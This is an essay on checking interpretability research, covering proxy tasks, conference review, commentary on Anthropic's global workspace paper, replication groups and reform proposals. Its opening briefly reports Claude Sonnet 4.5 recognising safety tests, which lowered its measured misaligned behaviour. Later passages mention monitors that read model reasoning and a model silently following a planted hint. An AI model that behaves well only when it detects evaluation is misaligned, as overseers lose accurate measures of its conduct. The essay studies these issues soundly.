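*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes judging research by measurable success on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal. It describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, largely because the model had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness and the rate rose to about 8%, a useful result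 that didn't require a complete account of the model's mechanisms.

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also supports their view. They worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and learned little from better reconstruction scores about what the method was good for. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly wrong, and this and other results led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

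Lan and colleagues reply that "works" needs a definition. A steering method may do well on a benchmark that omits cases that matter in practice. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team, also warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely that task is to diverge from the real goal. The DeepMind team had already raised this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now".

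Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They too cite the failure of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data. The DeepMind team takes this failure to show the value of practical tests, while Joshi and colleagues conclude from it that the original training data hadn't determined which features would generalise.

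A practical test is enough for a practical claim about the conditions tested. It is weaker evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation may predict the same success. When it does, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with a successful rerun. A test that the wrong explanation should fail is more informative. The DeepMind team would accept such a test, since they count a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task.

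In the Sonnet 4.5 case, subtracting the direction might have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or the steering might have disrupted the model and caused some of the bad behaviour. Steering with random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Anyone using the 8% figure to decide whether to release the model would need to know which explanation is right.

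## Who checks interpretability research, and what would get more of it checked?

Nobody has the job of repeating interpretability experiments. Reviewers read papers submitted to conferences, companies that publish their own work sometimes invite outsiders to comment on it, and a few groups replicate results after publication. These checks catch different faults, and only some involve running experiments.

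### Conference review

NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with every paper. In it they state, among other things, whether their claims match their results, whether they give enough detail for others to reproduce the main experiments, whether they report error bars, and whether they provide data and code. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it doesn't provide code, unless the code is central to its contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

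A checklist can expose missing information, such as an unreported number of seeds, but not whether the reported information is right, because reviewers don't have to run anything. Wang and colleagues could honestly have answered "yes" to questions about both detail and code for their GPT-2 circuit, and reviewers still wouldn't have learned how much the circuit's score depends on the order of averaging. Miller and colleagues discovered this by writing their own code.

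Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that conferences are also bad at correcting errors later. Reviewers have a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. Conferences generally have no editorial board that could remove an accepted paper and no way to attach a correction to it, so the authors decide whether to act. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly during review, but few readers see these comments and no independent expert checks them.

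One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples is close to interpretability. A paper in *Nature* and two that NeurIPS selected as spotlights reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop representations like those in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and others later found that the researchers had built these representations in through subtle design choices, and that the task itself didn't produce them. A reviewer would probably have had to train more networks to notice this. Schaeffer and colleagues took part in several of the disputes they describe, and they concede that some of their anecdotes probably have another side.

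### Invited commentary on the "global workspace" paper

A company can avoid conference review by publishing on its own website. Anthropic did this in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. According to this theory, most brain processing is unconscious, and people become conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to the rest of the brain.

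Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar using a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction:

direction for a token = average, over many texts, of the change in that token's logit (now or later in the text) per small change in the activation

If an activation has a large component along the direction for "spider", the model is ready to output "spider", whether or not it does. The "J-space" consists of the activations that a few such directions can describe. In one test, the model had to infer that a question was about an ant and give the number of legs an ant has. When the researchers swapped the direction for "ant" with the one for "spider", the answer changed from 6 to 8.

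Anthropic invited seven outside researchers to respond and published the results as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They ran no experiments on the model but exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They italicized their discussion of findings that appeared after their first draft, so readers can see some of what changed.

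| What Dehaene and Naccache raised | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|
| In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all | When the input is ambiguous, later layers quickly settle on one interpretation |
| A capacity of about 25 concepts seems high compared with human working memory | Many of the 25 overlap, leaving about six distinct ideas |
| People need the workspace to resist an automatic response | The model may need it too, according to a new test |

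For the new test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that hinted at something without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail about five times as often when asked for a different one.

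These are substantial additions, and the second reduced the estimated capacity to about a quarter. But Anthropic ran all the new tests itself, and Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the outcome because the paper applies their theory. They also disclose that Claude Opus 4.8 helped write the first draft of their commentary.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote the second commentary for Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They didn't run experiments either. They thought the evidence was strong that the model can report and reason with certain representations, but weaker that these form one connected system. For example, Gurnee and colleagues had found attention heads that copy J-space directions more faithfully, on average, than other directions. Butlin and colleagues pointed out that heads that each copied only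 part of the J-space could produce the same average. They also noted that the paper doesn't claim to have found the separate specialised modules that the workspace connects in the traditional theory. They still accepted the term "global workspace".

### The one commentator who ran the experiments

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, extended the work by building a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

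| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while doing something else | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers for input, workspace and output | Similar, but less clean |
| Multilingual and typo tests | Replicated |
| Recalling a fact in two steps | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
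| Poetry and arithmetic | Not replicated |

In two-step recall, a model could complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first working out "France" and then "Paris". If swapping the direction for "France" with another country's changes the answer, this suggests that the model used "France" as a step. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step in the workspace layers worked much better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. In Qwen it didn't, so similarity could still explain the result. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy.

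Nanda concludes that he replicated the paper's core claims. His results support the basic claim that the lens finds directions that affect the output of another model, Qwen. But he described Anthropic's experiments on two-step recall, poetry and arithmetic as especially convincing, and his own tests in those areas either failed or gave results with a simpler explanation. He suggests that the failures in poetry and arithmetic may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. Until someone finds out which, the evidence that models use this space for multi-step reasoning is stronger for Claude than for models in general.

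In this case, invited commentary gave readers expert criticism and a partial replication as soon as the paper came out. But the company chose the commentators, and none of them could reject the paper.

### A critic who wanted more

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) finds this process inadequate. He doubts that the paper will ever go through peer review, and complains that its size makes it hard for commentators to address everything in time. He writes that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for a full replication, though he credits the company for releasing the lens code.

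His main objection is that the argument is circular, because Gurnee and colleagues selected directions for their effect on what the model says, then found that the model could report them. This is a fair criticism of the reporting tests, but not of some other results. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model gave the wrong answer when asked which language a passage was in, yet it continued the passage in Spanish. Selecting directions that affect what the model says doesn't guarantee that swapping them will leave ordinary next-word prediction unchanged.

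Hoel has better evidence against the sharp division into three bands of layers. Someone outside Anthropic ran the released code on several open models and didn't find that division. Hoel acknowledges that this wasn't an exact replication, but Nanda also found less distinct bands. Gurnee and colleagues themselves note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that plotting only a subset of layers makes it look sharper than it is. The claim of a sharp division should therefore be limited to Sonnet 4.5, and may be overstated even there.

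### Groups that replicate published work

Second Look Research ran a fellowship in summer 2026 to replicate AI safety research. Its fellows found incomplete code, code whose settings differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code. A reader can learn from the paper that the code is missing, but usually only someone who tries to run the code will notice that its settings are different.

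The group considers its replications on newer models among its most interesting results. For example, Google tested whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and the group found that the findings still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those Google used. A test like this needs only the model's text, unlike experiments that patch or ablate activations.

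Second Look Research estimates that rerunning a paper's experiments on a new model would usually cost between $0 and $5,000. This estimate mainly covers papers the group has already replicated, so it leaves out the work of getting the original experiment to run. A capable undergraduate could run several reruns overnight, and a more experienced colleague would check the report. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. The group plans a pilot in autumn 2026 with one part-time undergraduate. It intends to publish uneventful results too, which would reduce the selective reporting discussed in the previous section.

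Even a recent interpretability method can need little computing. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts to build their lens, but their own tests showed that ten work almost as well. Nanda's team used 25, which cut the computing to a fortieth. The team also built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight Nvidia H200 chips, though they didn't check that one carefully.

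According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Joelle Pineau and others began the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge with papers from ICLR 2018, and it now has its own conference. Its interpretability reports include reproductions of StylEx and CartoonX, two methods for explaining image classifiers' decisions. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also invites reproducibility studies and awards them a certification.

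Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these efforts focus on whether a result can be reproduced. They are less suited to cases where the result is reproducible but the conclusion is wrong, which may be the more common problem in interpretability. In the permutation dispute, for example, later teams saw the same patterns in the neurons but rejected the explanation.

### Why so few people do it

Miller values reimplementation over rerunning released code because it is more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices. In his experience, many AI safety papers have important flaws of this kind that nobody ever notices. But reimplementation takes a long time and often brings little reward. He did it mainly because he was building a software library and needed the code anyway.

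Nanda also had a practical reason, since he wanted to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. If this is typical, researchers will mostly check methods they want to use themselves. A claim that nobody else needs, such as one about a single circuit in one model, may never be checked.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe similar incentives elsewhere in machine learning. One researcher found that a paper had made its new training method look better by comparing it with a badly tuned standard method. He reported this only on Twitter, saying that the research community wouldn't value a publication about it. Published criticism can also get little attention. A peer-reviewed reply to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a well-known 2019 paper, has received 2% as many citations as the original.

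### Continuous public reviewing

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, linked to the specific claims they concern. These are now scattered across blogs, chat servers and social media. For example, one researcher retested the GPT-2 circuit using causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations the explanation treats as irrelevant, and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, so people who read only the paper would not see it.

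There is already a similar case with the J-lens. An outsider used the released code to test whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The lens did no better than counting words in the model's written response. This result, too, appeared in an online comment. It comes from one test on one small model, but anyone planning to use the lens as a detector would want to know about it.

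The site would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that a circuit's score held only under mean ablation, the site would alert anyone following a claim based on that score. Contributors could build public portfolios of their reviews and replications, which might help them find jobs. This would address the lack of reward only if employers took the portfolios seriously.

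Over time, users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for auditors. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of a model that labels patients' symptoms as urgent or non-urgent. Its researchers judge a component important because patching it raises the probability of "urgent". An auditor recalculates the effect as a logit difference and finds that it disappears. The table uses made-up logits and only three possible answers to show how this can happen.

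| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | Other | Probability of "urgent" | "Urgent" minus "non-urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0 |
| After patching | 3 | 3 | 1 | 47% | 0 |

The patch makes both medical labels more likely and other answers less likely, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two labels.

One objection to guidelines is that they would restrict researchers. Lan and colleagues reply that theirs would set only minimal requirements, each with a stated justification, and that users could remove any that proved arbitrary. They answer the objection that the field is too young by arguing that early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, and that organising the research will get harder as it grows. Others may object that methods change too fast, but Lan and colleagues expect general approaches such as activation patching and steering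 to last.

These replies are more convincing for rules about reporting than for rules about method. Mean and resample ablation test different things, as the circuit for recalling athletes' sports showed, so a guideline that required one of them would be wrong for some claims. Requiring authors to state which ablation they used and how many seeds they tried would restrict hardly any of them.

### A conference track for refutations

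Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Its reviewers would judge whether a criticism is rigorous, concerns a central claim and could change what the field believes. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. This would give critics a publication that counts towards their careers.

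Sceptics can argue that conferences already accept important critiques, including an award-winning paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are often harder to publish, because many reviewers don't care about the work being critiqued and a few have ties to its authors.

A track could also encourage petty or hostile submissions, and the refutations themselves could be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a critique of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. The critique's authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict review standards, possibly with several rounds of exchange between a critique's authors and its reviewers, and a special role for the criticized paper's authors. This seems necessary, but it would add to reviewers'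 work, and Schaeffer and colleagues say there aren't enough qualified reviewers.

No major conference had such a track in June 2025, when they proposed it and suggested starting with a pilot. NeurIPS set a precedent by creating a separate track for datasets and benchmarks after concluding that researchers had too little incentive to publish them there. The website Lan and colleagues propose is further from adoption. It had no users when they described it, and they advise against relying on any auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.
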